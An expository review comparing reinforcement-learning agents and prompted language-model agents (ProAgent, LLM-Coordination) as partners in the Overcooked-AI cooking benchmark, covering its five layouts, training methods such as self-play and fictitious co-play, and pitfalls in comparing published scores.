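# Language-model agents and trained reinforcement-learning agents in Overcooked: who scores higher, and on which layouts

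## The cooking game, its five layouts and how teams are scored

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game on a small grid, which researchers use to test whether an artificial agent can work with a partner it has never met. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, and it has since become a standard benchmark. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 700 papers study teamwork between strangers in this game.

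For years, researchers tested neural networks that had learned the game by playing it for millions of steps, usually in the same kitchen used for the test. Since 2023, some studies have instead used a large language model as one of the two players. The model, which learned from text and has not practiced the game, reads a written description of the kitchen and picks its next task. Researchers are still testing whether recent language models make better partners than agents trained on the game. *NestRL* (2026) puts GPT-6.1 inside ProAgent, an early design for a language-model player, and gives it the same partners as the paper's trained agents.

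### The rules

A kitchen is a grid of squares. Players walk on the floor squares, and the remaining squares hold counters, pots, a serving hatch, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. At every time step, both players simultaneously choose one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the square the player is facing. For example, a player picks up an onion when facing an onion dispenser and puts it down when facing an empty counter. A player can carry one thing at a time.

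A soup needs three onions in one pot. In the usual version, the pot starts cooking by itself when the third onion goes in, and the soup is ready 20 steps later. A player then brings a dish to the pot, fills it and carries it to the serving hatch. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, whichever player makes it. Nothing else counts towards the score, so a pot with only two onions when time runs out earns no points. An episode, or one complete game, normally lasts 400 steps.

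Both players can always see the whole kitchen, but neither knows what the other will do next, and a wrong guess wastes steps. According to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), when both players try to enter the same square, neither moves. Two players who meet head-on in a corridor can therefore stay stuck for the rest of the game if neither gives way.

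### The five layouts

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, which most later studies have also used. Some kitchens mainly test movement (whether two players can keep out of each other's way), while others mainly test strategy (who should do which job).

**Cramped Room** has six floor squares, three across and two deep. The map, which *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces as text, has the pot in the middle of the top wall, an onion dispenser at each end of the room, and the dish dispenser and serving hatch in the bottom wall. Either player can make a whole soup alone within a few steps, so the difficulty is avoiding collisions. A player at the pot with a full dish can deliver it in three actions (right, down, interact). Going down first takes four (down, right, down, interact), because the player has to turn to face the hatch. Carroll and colleagues observed that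 agents trained only with copies of themselves kept to the shorter path even when a person standing in the top right corner blocked it.

**Asymmetric Advantages** has two separate kitchens, each with its own onions, dishes and hatch, and two pots between them that both players can reach. The players cannot collide, and either could cook without help. However, one player has a short route from onions to pots, while the other has a short route from pots to hatch. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which one pot holds a finished soup and the other still needs an onion. A human player is close to the finished soup and a dish dispenser, and may well go for the dish. The team does better if the human adds the missing onion and the partner delivers the soup, because each player then does the job that suits their side of the map.

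**Coordination Ring** is a single loop of floor squares around a central counter. The onions are at the bottom left and the pots at the top right, so players must travel between opposite corners on a path one square wide to make each soup. Two players do fine if they walk in the same direction around the loop, but collide if they walk in opposite directions. The direction of travel is therefore a *convention*, a habit of dividing or arranging the work that helps only if both players follow it.

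In **Forced Coordination**, a counter cuts the room in two, and neither player can finish a soup alone. In the text description that *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives its language model, one player can reach the onions and plates but not the cookers or the delivery area, and the reverse is true for the other player. They can pass items only across three squares of shared counter, so each soup takes four hand-overs (three onions and a plate). The players can't collide, but if one stops working, the team scores nothing more. Even when both play sensibly, they spend a good deal of time waiting, and *ZSC-Eval* (2023) adds a variant with onions and pots on both sides partly to reduce this.

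**Counter Circuit** is also a ring, but a larger one, with a long counter in the middle, the onions on one side of it and the pots on the other. Either player can carry onions all the way round, or lay them on the central counter for the partner to pick up from the far side, which Carroll and colleagues call a "non-obvious coordination strategy". In one of the text descriptions in Agashe and colleagues, a player at an onion dispenser is six steps from the nearer pot, with the partner in the way, while the nearest square of shared counter is within reach. Carrying three onions round takes five legs of six steps, or 30 steps for one soup. Passing them over the counter saves nearly all of that walking, but only if the partner is on the other side and takes them.

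### Kinds of partner

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward when something useful happens, and an algorithm adjusts its network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model with a fixed prompt also has a policy, although nobody trained it on the game.

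Every score in this field depends on two policies, one per seat. For policies π₁ and π₂, the expected score of the team is

S(π₁, π₂) = E[ R₀ + R₁ + … + R₃₉₉ ],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, 20 if a player delivers a soup at that step and 0 otherwise. The E stands for the average over everything random in the game, including the players' own choices. The score is thus 20 times the expected number of soups.

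In a *matched pair*, both players are of the same kind, such as two copies of one trained network or two instances of one language model, and the test measures S(π, π). In *cross-play*, the agent plays with a partner it did not train with, and the test measures S(π, π′). Zhang, Liang and colleagues use "cross-play" only for agents trained by the same method from different random seeds, whereas Agashe and colleagues use it for any unseen partner. The wider sense is more useful for comparing language models with trained agents, because the two are produced by different methods.

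Cross-play is meant to measure *zero-shot coordination*, the ability to play well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as effective cooperation with previously unseen partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter definition from earlier work, in which the goal is a training algorithm whose separate runs produce agents that can play with one another, which rules out any reliance on arbitrary conventions.

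How far the two tests can diverge depends on the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately, each with copies of itself, and then tried out all the pairings:

| Layout | Matched pair | Cross-play | Soups lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 0.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 5.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 3.1 |
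| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 5.2 |

In the first two kitchens there are few good ways to play, so separately trained agents end up with compatible habits. In the other three, teams deliver three to six fewer soups a game when the partners trained separately. Gessler and colleagues argue that most of this loss occurs because a partner with slightly different timing or movements leads the agent into situations that never came up in training, where it fails. They attribute less of it to clashing conventions. To test this, they started training episodes from situations that had arisen between mismatched partners, while each agent still trained only with itself. Cross-play scores rose to 198 in Coordination Ring, 193 in Forced Coordination and 140 in Counter Circuit. The researchers conclude that the original game is a poor test of coordination itself. That is a fairly strong conclusion, given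 that gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in the two ring-shaped kitchens, but the experiment does show that a low cross-play score is weak evidence of clashing conventions.

"Self-play" is a training method in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, but many papers also use the term for the test with a matched pair. Agashe and colleagues use it both ways. They describe "self-play" experiments as those where the participants are of the same type, and their table of results for that setting includes a trained baseline called "Self-Play". A language model can therefore have a self-play score without having been trained by self-play. From here on, the term refers only to the training method.

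### The human proxy

Tests with real people are slow and expensive, so most studies use a *human proxy*, a model trained to copy recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues made the proxies that nearly everyone uses, including the language-model studies by Zhang, Yang and colleagues and by Agashe and colleagues. They recorded pairs of people playing over the web and threw out games that were cut short or very poor, leaving 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They split the games in half and trained a small network on each half by *behaviour cloning*, in which the network learns to predict what the person did next in each recorded situation. One network was available as a training partner. They held back the other, the human proxy, for testing.

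The copies sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the partner, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a copy take a random action after three or more steps in the same position.

When the models that stand in for human players played with themselves, most did about as well as an average human in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Agashe and colleagues, a behaviour-cloned agent paired with the proxy in Forced Coordination scores 20.5 from one seat and 31.0 from the other, or about one to one and a half soups per game. A low score with the proxy in that kitchen may therefore reflect the proxy as much as the agent under test. The proxy also never learns during a game, as real people do. In the user study by Carroll and colleagues, participants worked out which route the agent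 was going to take and moved out of its way.

### Reading the scores

Each delivery is worth 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups, or one every 40 steps in a 400-step episode. Each soup cooks for 20 steps, so at that score the pot in a one-pot kitchen is cooking half the time. A pot can produce at most 20 soups per episode, and fewer in practice because loading and emptying it also take time.

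What one person could score alone is a rough guide to the low end of team scores. Carroll and colleagues used estimates of this as cut-offs for discarding bad games: 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in Coordination Ring and 180 in Counter Circuit, all for games of about 1,200 steps. Scaled to 400 steps, the cut-offs are about 73, 93, 50 and 60. A team that scores 60 in Counter Circuit therefore does no better than one competent player whose partner stays out of the way.

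Each soup is worth 20 points, so a one-point gap between two averages amounts to one extra soup in every twenty games. Published tables print the best number in bold, which can make a gap this small look meaningful. In Cramped Room, Zhang and colleagues report 197.3 for ProAgent and 196.3 for the best of the trained agents, with stated errors of 6.1 and 16.8. That difference is too small to support a ranking. They ran five episodes for each pairing, so one soup more or less in a single episode moves that pairing's average by four points. Agashe and colleagues played only one game from each seat when they tested GPT-4-turbo with the human proxy, so a single soup moves each result by the full 20 points.

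Scores also depend on an agent's starting position. Papers label the two positions Player 0 and Player 1, and in Forced Coordination the position decides which half of the kitchen a player works in. In the policy-tree study by Zhang and colleagues, agents from population-based training, in which several agents learn together, average 21.3 in that kitchen as Player 0 and 61.3 as Player 1. Agents from fictitious co-play, in which one agent learns with saved versions of others, average 56.3 as Player 0 and 18.8 as Player 1. Reporting only one position could therefore make either method look about three times as good as the other. Studies can avoid this by reporting both positions or by swapping them every other episode, as *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) does.

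The same paper notes that there are several versions of the game and that they differ greatly in difficulty. In Cramped Room, for example, agents trained by self-play with the same standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), score 198.8 as a matched pair in the table of Agashe and colleagues and 259 in that of Gessler and colleagues. The difference is about three soups, which is larger than most of the gaps between language models and trained agents in that kitchen. Episode length can also vary. Zhang and colleagues used games of 200 steps in their tests with real people, so 100 points there represent the same pace as 200 points in a standard game. Scores can therefore be compared safely within one table, but only with care between papers.

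## The case for training: self-play, population-based training and fictitious co-play

Researchers who train agents for Overcooked-AI think that an agent that plays badly with strangers has practised with too few kinds of partner, and that more varied practice would help. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes exposure to diverse training partners as the key to a robust collaborator. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent that could coordinate with infinitely many different partners could coordinate with people too. In both methods, the agent learns by playing the game for score, which takes a great deal of computer time but no recordings of human play.

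### Self-play, step by step

Carroll and colleagues trained their self-play agents with PPO, which repeats four steps over millions of moves:

1. Two copies of the network play a batch of games. The network reads the kitchen as a stack of 20 grids, each recording one kind of fact, such as where the dispensers are or which way a player is facing. The player then picks an action at random, according to the probabilities that the network gives.
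2. The algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action. Later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a 20-point soup delivered 50 steps later counts for about 12 points.
3. The algorithm compares this total with what the network had predicted for that situation. The difference is the *advantage* of the action, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected.
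4. The algorithm changes the network's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The next batch then begins, with both copies updated.

PPO differs from simpler algorithms in keeping each change small. If r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A is the advantage, the algorithm maximises the average of

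min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. Carroll and colleagues set ε to 0.05. If a successful action had a probability of 0.20, the algorithm gains nothing by raising it above 0.21 in that batch.

An untrained network rarely finishes a soup by chance, so the researchers also gave small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and taking a soup out. They reduced these rewards to zero over the first few million steps, after which only deliveries earned a reward.

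### Why self-play produces private conventions

Suppose that a kitchen allows two conventions, clockwise and anticlockwise, and that a team scores 200 points if both players follow the same one and 0 otherwise. If one player goes clockwise with probability p and the other with probability q, the expected score is

S = 200 × [ pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ].

In self-play p and q are equal, because both players use the same network. Suppose a new network starts at p = 0.55. Going clockwise then earns 110 points on average and going anticlockwise earns 90, so PPO makes clockwise more likely. At p = 0.7 the two choices earn 140 and 60, so PPO favours clockwise more strongly. Training ends with p close to 1 and a score of 200. A second run that starts at p = 0.45 ends with p close to 0 and also scores 200.

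Each agent gets the full score when its partner follows the same convention. A partner from another training run has an even chance of following that convention, so the agent scores 100 on average with such partners.

An agent could avoid this by watching which way its partner sets off and then following. If watching took 10 of the 400 steps, the agent would score about 195 with either kind of stranger. During self-play, however, the partner always goes the same way, so watching only lowers the score by about five points, and training removes a habit that the agent would need later. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, call the result *convention overfitting*.

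Carroll and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the real game. In Asymmetric Advantages, their self-play agents used only the top pot. When a human partner filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually relied on one direction of travel for each part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

The example suggests training with varied partners. If half the practice partners go clockwise and half go anticlockwise, an agent that always goes clockwise earns 100 in training and one that watches first earns 195, so training rewards watching first. But the example assumes that clashing conventions cause the whole loss. As Gessler and colleagues argue, much of it may instead come from unfamiliar situations, in which case training might need a different kind of variety.

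### Population-based training and the first tests with people

One way to get varied partners is to train several agents together. Carroll and colleagues trained three networks this way, in every possible pairing. After each round, the algorithm replaced the worst performer with a copy of the best and raised or lowered some of the copy's training settings, such as its learning rate, by a quarter.

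In a cooperative game, this selection can remove the variety it is supposed to provide. Suppose two of the three agents in the example go clockwise and the third goes anticlockwise. The first two score 200 with each other and 0 with the third, an average of 100. The third scores 0 with both. The algorithm therefore replaces the only agent that has a different convention with a copy of a clockwise agent. Strouse and colleagues point out that agents trained together in a game with a shared score tend to end up playing the same way anyway, and they suspect that a population of three was too small to stay diverse. Their own version, with 32 agents in random pairings, did significantly better than self-play.

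In 2019, Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play and population-based training with a third agent, also trained with PPO, whose partner was a behaviour-cloned model of human play. Later papers call this third method PPO-BC or behavioural cloning play. On most layouts, training the agent from scratch with this partner failed because it learned to leave the cooking to the partner. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually introduced the model of human play.

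When paired with the human proxy, the agents from self-play and population-based training struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with a model of human play did much better. Next, 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with human data scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of its rivals in the other two. Overall, it beat self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01).

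The advantage over self-play is less certain than that p-value suggests. The researchers excluded 41 games, many because the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way to see what would happen. With those games included, the comparison with self-play gives p = .06. The advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy, perhaps because people adapted to the self-play agents.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the human copy helped only because its erratic play exposed the learner to a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should then have given the same benefit and did not. But they accepted that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance without any human data.

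### Fictitious co-play

Two years later, Strouse and colleagues showed that it could. Fictitious co-play, or FCP, has two stages. In the first, the researchers train 32 agents by self-play, each separately and from different random weights. Because the agents never train with each other, they can settle on different conventions. The researchers keep three saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and one from the end. This gives a pool of 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. Saving the earlier versions requires no extra training.

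In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from the pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. It is looking for a *best response*, the policy that scores highest on average with this fixed set of partners. If P is the pool,

π_FCP = the policy π that maximises (1/96) × Σ S(π, π′), summed over every π′ in P.

The network has a memory of earlier steps, so it can base its next action on what the partner has done so far in the game. Each training run lasts a billion steps and takes three to eight days.

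Strouse and colleagues kept the network and learning algorithm the same for every method and changed only the practice partners. FCP agents beat the agents from self-play, from joint training of 32 agents and from training with a human copy, whether the test partner was a human proxy, a varied set of new self-play agents or a set of untrained ones. To find out which part of the pool mattered, the researchers also trained a version with only the fully trained partners. The table gives soups per game of 540 steps, averaged over the five layouts:

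| Test partner | FCP with all checkpoints | FCP with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Partners from separate runs differ in their conventions, and including checkpoints adds partners with different levels of skill. Removing the checkpoints more than halves the score with the human proxy, even though partners from 32 separate runs remain. A pool from only four runs, with checkpoints, still yields 8.4 soups. Practice with weak players therefore helped the agent more than practice with many experts who had different habits. This fits Gessler and colleagues' explanation, since a weak partner leads the agent into situations that two experts never reach. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 raises the score only from 10.6 soups to 10.8.

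The test with people had 114 participants, recruited through the website Prolific. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of partners and kitchens, and after every two games said which partner they preferred. Teams with an FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (p < .001 in each case), and in each kitchen FCP at least matched the best of the others. Participants also preferred FCP, although its lead over the agent trained with human data was narrow (p = .047). In kitchens with two pots, people and the FCP agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

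These results do not show how FCP would compare with a method that made better use of human data. The agent trained with a human copy had a single partner, a model of human play learned from half of five recorded games per layout. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods might work better than using either alone.

### Choosing the practice partners: MEP, COLE and HSP

FCP relies on chance to produce a variety of conventions. In the example with two directions, all the separate runs could go clockwise. Later methods use the same two stages, or similar ones, but try to produce a better pool of partners.

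**Maximum-entropy population-based training (MEP)**, from Zhao and colleagues, pays agents in the pool for acting differently. Let π̄ be the average policy of the pool, so that π̄(a|s) is the probability that an agent picked at random takes action a in situation s. Each agent in the pool earns

R(s, a) − α log π̄(a|s),

where R is the game's reward and α sets the size of the bonus. If the pool takes an action 90% of the time in some situation, the bonus for taking it is 0.1α. If the pool takes it only 10% of the time, the bonus is 2.3α. This pushes the agents to spread out over different actions, which raises the *entropy* of the average policy, a measure of how evenly it divides its choices.

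The bonus can also encourage plain randomness. In Counter Circuit, Zhao and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 with the largest bonuses they tried. The maximum for six actions is log 6, or about 1.79, so the pool as a whole was choosing every action equally often. Players acting at random would produce the same entropy, so high entropy on its own is weak evidence of useful variety.

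In the second stage, MEP gives the learner more practice with partners it scores badly with. A learner that meets all partners equally often can raise its average by doing very well with the easy ones without improving with the rest. If it practised only with whichever partner was currently hardest, it would maximise its worst score in the pool instead of its average.

**COLE**, short for cooperative open-ended learning, adds agents to the pool one at a time. At each step, it estimates how well the existing agents work with one another, then trains a new agent mainly with those that are hardest to work with.

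**Hidden-utility self-play (HSP)**, from Yu and colleagues, targets a different problem. Every agent in an FCP or MEP pool is trained to deliver soups, whether it does so well or badly, but a person may have other preferences. The researchers give the example of a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make onion or tomato soup but tomatoes take longer to fetch. Every agent in the FCP pool learned to cook onions. When a human partner started a tomato soup, the FCP agent added onions and ruined it.

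HSP creates partners with such preferences by giving them a secret reward,

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where each φ records an event, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and the weights w are random. One agent trains on the secret reward while its teammate trains on the normal score. The researchers repeat this with many sets of weights, keep the agents whose behaviour differs most, and combine them with an equal number of MEP agents. The final agent trains with this pool on the normal score. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is the right way to play under some hidden reward. The proof does not cover people who change their approach during the game.

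With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent scored 277.9 in Distant Tomato, against 15.6 for FCP and 20.1 for MEP. The standard onion-only kitchens leave less room for preferences, and the differences there are much smaller. The table gives scores with the human proxy from the two starting positions. Its top row holds the best results that Yu and colleagues found in earlier papers, and the other rows are their own training runs:

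| Method | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 141 / 85 | 93 / 107 | 55 / 56 |
| FCP | 283 / 204 | 161 / 161 | 96 / 93 |
| MEP | 292 / 203 | 162 / 164 | 109 / 111 |
| HSP | 300 / 217 | 160 / 161 | 107 / 107 |

The biggest jump is between the first two rows. Yu and colleagues roughly doubled the best published score in four of the six cells by training an existing method with their own code and settings. The choice between FCP, MEP and HSP then changed the score by less than a fifth. When they ran 50 or 100 games in parallel instead of 300, their final agent's training became unstable, and in three kitchens it broke down. An agent labelled "FCP" in a table can therefore be strong or weak, depending on who trained it and how.

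In a test with 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens, all the methods scored about the same in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. HSP did better in Counter Circuit, where it was more likely to pass onions across the central counter.

### Trained agents since 2023

CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), is one of several newer methods that deliberately look for different conventions. It trains the agents in the pool one after another. Each new agent is rewarded for its score with a copy of itself, minus a penalty for playing well with the earlier agent that suits it best. If the first agent in the example goes clockwise, the second does best by going anticlockwise. However, the new agent can also lower the penalty by learning to recognise when its partner is not its copy and then playing badly on purpose, which doesn't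 produce a new way to play. To prevent this, CoMeDi adds training games that begin with moves from mismatched partners and continue with the agent's own copy, so that the agent learns to play properly from those positions too. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent was the only one of four to score above the average for a human paired with an expert human (p = .045).

All these extra games take a lot of computation, and each new agent needs more as the pool grows. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) replace many of the real games with simulated ones. They train a *world model*, a network that predicts what the kitchen will look like after each pair of actions, and let the agents practise in the simulated kitchen. They also start some of the simulated self-play from positions that mismatched partners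 had reached, much as Gessler and colleagues did. They report that the total number of real game steps then grows only in proportion to the size of the pool, and that the pool is about as diverse as those from earlier methods. Other researchers combine the two approaches by using a language model to write the practice partners.

A second change concerns the kitchen. Most of the agents described so far learned one kitchen per network and are of little use anywhere else, whereas a language model can read the description of a kitchen it has never seen. Back in 2019, Carroll and colleagues had wanted to train one agent for arbitrary kitchens, and guessed that this might force self-play agents to learn more general ways of coordinating. Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, does this with varied partners as well. A generator produces kitchens with the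 onions, pots and hatch in different places. Six agents learn by self-play across these kitchens, and they and their checkpoints become the pool. The final agent then maximises the average of

S(π, π′; m)

over random partners π′ and random kitchens m. Its network must also predict the next state of the kitchen. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so the network has to pick up information about the partner to predict well. When the researchers removed this task, scores between separately trained agents fell.

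Zhang and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of CECP's training. The rival methods, self-play, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE (which rewards an agent for identifying its partner), trained separate agents for each of those kitchens. CECP still scored higher on average, both in pairings of separately trained agents and with human proxies. In 100 other new kitchens, the agents that had trained in a single kitchen failed. Seventy-three people then played with six of the agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. CECP scored highest in both, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

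Greater partner variety does not seem to explain CECP's success. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents in each pool act in the same situation. The average over the five kitchens was 0.299 for CECP's pool, 0.309 for FCP's and 0.429 for CoMeDi's. CECP's agent beat both FCP's and CoMeDi's, even though by this measure its practice partners were no more varied than FCP's and clearly less varied than CoMeDi's. The change of kitchens and the prediction task more likely explain its success, although the comparison does not separate their effects from those of other differences in training.

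Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, borrow a technique from language models. Their agent is a *transformer*, the type of network that underlies most language models, but they train it on records of Overcooked games. They create partners with hidden preferences, as in HSP, and train a best response to each one. The transformer then learns to predict what the best response would do, given a record of earlier games with that partner. With a new partner, the record starts empty and grows with each game, so the agent's play changes while its weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues report better results than HSP, MEP and several methods designed for fast adaptation. However, the agent needs a handful of games to adapt, so its results do not measure strict zero-shot coordination. Only two of the five kitchens tested, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, come from the standard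 set.

The FCP recipe is also still in use. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes an agent that trains with 16 varied self-play partners, including some from intermediate checkpoints. The agent is tested with new partners produced by the same procedure, so the results are weak evidence of how it would cope with another kind of partner, such as a person or a language model.

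Zhang and colleagues do not compare CECP with any language-model agents. Wang and colleagues and Loo and colleagues describe tests with trained agents and with people in their introductions, but mention none with language-model agents. Studies of prompted agents mostly compare them with agents trained by self-play, population-based training, FCP, MEP and COLE, all of which date from 2023 or earlier. Beating those agents does not show that a language model would beat CECP, which can also play in kitchens it has never seen.

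## The case for prompting: how ProAgent and the LLM-Coordination agents play

Zhang and colleagues, who built ProAgent, agree that a trained agent depends on varied practice partners, but their agent doesn't practice. Instead, they describe the game to a language model that has already learned common sense from text. Agashe and colleagues make a similar case for their LLM-Coordination agent. They expect a language model to reason about the game and its partner, and so to avoid "arbitrary joint interactions", habits that two agents share only because they trained together.

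A prompted model has never trained with a copy of itself, so it has not learned to move around a ring-shaped kitchen in one fixed direction, as a self-play agent does. It also needs no training for a new kitchen or a new partner. The researchers rewrite the description of the kitchen without changing the model's weights.

A language model produces text, but the game accepts only moves and "interact". Both groups therefore built a *scaffold*, ordinary code that describes the game in words, limits or checks the model's choices, and moves the player around the grid.

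### One decision by ProAgent

Zhang and colleagues show a few steps of a game in Cramped Room. At step 38, ProAgent's player is holding a dish, its partner is holding an onion, and the pot contains a finished soup. ProAgent then chooses its next move in several stages.

Before the game starts, the researchers give the model a *knowledge library*, a long prompt in three parts. The first part sets the task: control one player, cooperate with another player who cannot communicate, and get a high score. The second part contains the rules, with a short list of *skills* that the model may choose from. Each skill has conditions, which the researchers write both in plain language and as short pieces of code:

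| Skill | Conditions in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Pick up an onion | Empty hands |
| Pick up a dish | Empty hands, and a soup cooking or ready |
| Put an onion in a pot | An onion in hand, and fewer than three in the pot |
| Fill a dish with soup | A dish in hand, and a soup cooking or ready |
| Deliver a soup | A soup in hand |
| Put an object on a counter | Something other than soup in hand |
| Wait | Between 1 and 20 steps |

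Some of these conditions are rules of the game, such as needing a soup in order to deliver one. Others are advice about good play. The game lets a player pick up a dish at any time, but the researchers forbid it until a soup is cooking, presumably so that a player isn't holding a dish while the pot still needs onions. In the first part of the prompt, they also forbid waiting, even though "wait" is on the list of skills.

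The third part is a set of worked examples. In one, the model's player holds an onion, the partner holds nothing, one pot is empty and the other has one onion. The example analysis has the model's player put the onion in a pot and the partner fetch another, then lists the matching skill for each. Zhang and colleagues treat the examples as optional but highly recommended.

During the game, code turns the state of the game into a few short sentences. In the published examples, these sentences describe what each player is holding and how full each pot is, but not where the players are standing. The researchers also instruct the model not to use location information. They had tried giving GPT-3.5 the map as a grid of symbols, but it could not work out the distances between objects. MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts images, also planned poorly from a picture of the kitchen.

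The language model, acting as the "Planner", then writes three things in order: an analysis of the scene, a prediction of the partner's next skill, and one skill for its own player. Writing the analysis first is a form of *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. At step 38, the model predicts that the partner will put an onion in the pot and chooses to fill its player's dish with soup. These skills fit together because the pot has no room for the onion until the soup comes out.

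Code then checks whether the skill is possible. Filling the dish passes because the player has a dish and the soup is ready. If a skill fails, the scaffold's Verificator prompts the language model to go through the conditions one by one and explain the problem. The Planner receives this explanation with the original prompt and chooses again. This repeats until the Planner picks a possible skill.

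The explanation can also be wrong. In one published example, the model chose to pick up an onion while the player was holding a dish. When the Verificator prompted it to check the conditions, its response described the player's hands as empty. It corrected the mistake only after being prompted to check again. In the final version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that one round of checking is usually enough.

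Once the model has a legal skill, the *controller* turns it into single steps on the grid. Zhang and colleagues used the controller that comes with Overcooked-AI, which finds a route by *best-first search*, always exploring the most promising square on its list of candidates next. At step 38 the player moves up to face the pot, at step 39 it interacts, and at step 40 it is holding the soup. The controller then reports success, and the Planner can choose the next skill.

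The researchers made one improvement to this controller, which now searches for another route when the partner blocks its path. When the Planner has no clear goal, the controller moves the player at random, which can break a deadlock with a partner who always takes the same path. The language model cannot give movement commands, so in Coordination Ring the controller decides which way round the player walks, a convention on which separately trained agents may clash.

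The scaffold also keeps a memory, which permanently stores the knowledge library and adds a record of each new state's text with the model's analysis, guess and chosen skill. For the next decision, the scaffold can add to the prompt either the K most recent records or the K whose text is most similar to the current state.

A mechanism called Belief Correction compares the model's guess with what the partner actually did. Suppose the model predicted that the partner would pick up a dish, but the partner picked up an onion. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to correct the guess. *Replacement* overwrites it with the real action, so that the model receives only what happened. *Annotation* keeps the guess but marks it as wrong, so that the model can analyze the mistake and avoid similar ones. In the final version of the paper, published in March 2024, the mechanism is called Belief Revision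 and keeps both the guesses and the real actions.

### The version that Zhang and colleagues tested

ProAgent's main published results come from GPT-3.5, although some later papers describe it as a GPT-4 agent. In their code repository, Zhang and colleagues give the exact version as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and date the main experiments to between June and August 2023. They tried GPT-4 only in an additional comparison of language models, in which the partner was a simple rule-based agent. They set the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, so it tends to give the same answer to the same prompt.

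The tested agent was also simpler than the full design. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts at three levels. At the first, the model only has to choose a skill. The second adds the analysis, and the third also adds the guess at the partner's intention. The main experiments used the second level, so the model did not have to predict what its partner would do, and Belief Revision had no recorded prediction to revise. The memory was also very short. It held only the most recent record according to the paper, and zero or one records according to the repository.

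The main scores therefore come from an agent that has almost no record of its partner's behaviour and doesn't explicitly predict it. The agent could still mention in its analysis what the partner ought to do next, as it does in the worked examples, but that is a judgement about what any sensible player would do in the current state, not something learned from how this particular partner plays. The researchers did include the prediction in a small test in Cramped Room, the kitchen where a wrong prediction is easiest to recover from.

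### The LLM-Coordination agent

Agashe and colleagues built their agent from three parts, which they call memory, reasoning and grounding. The memory contains the game description, the current state and a list of the agent's own earlier actions. The reasoning part is the language model, which chooses an action. The grounding part turns that action into single steps and filters out impossible actions, so it does what ProAgent's controller does and part of what its Verificator does.

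The opening prompt gives the model the role of helping Alice, who is playing with a partner called Bob. It covers the rules, the shape of the kitchen, the number of pots and dispensers, and, if a counter divides the kitchen, what each player can reach. It contains no worked examples.

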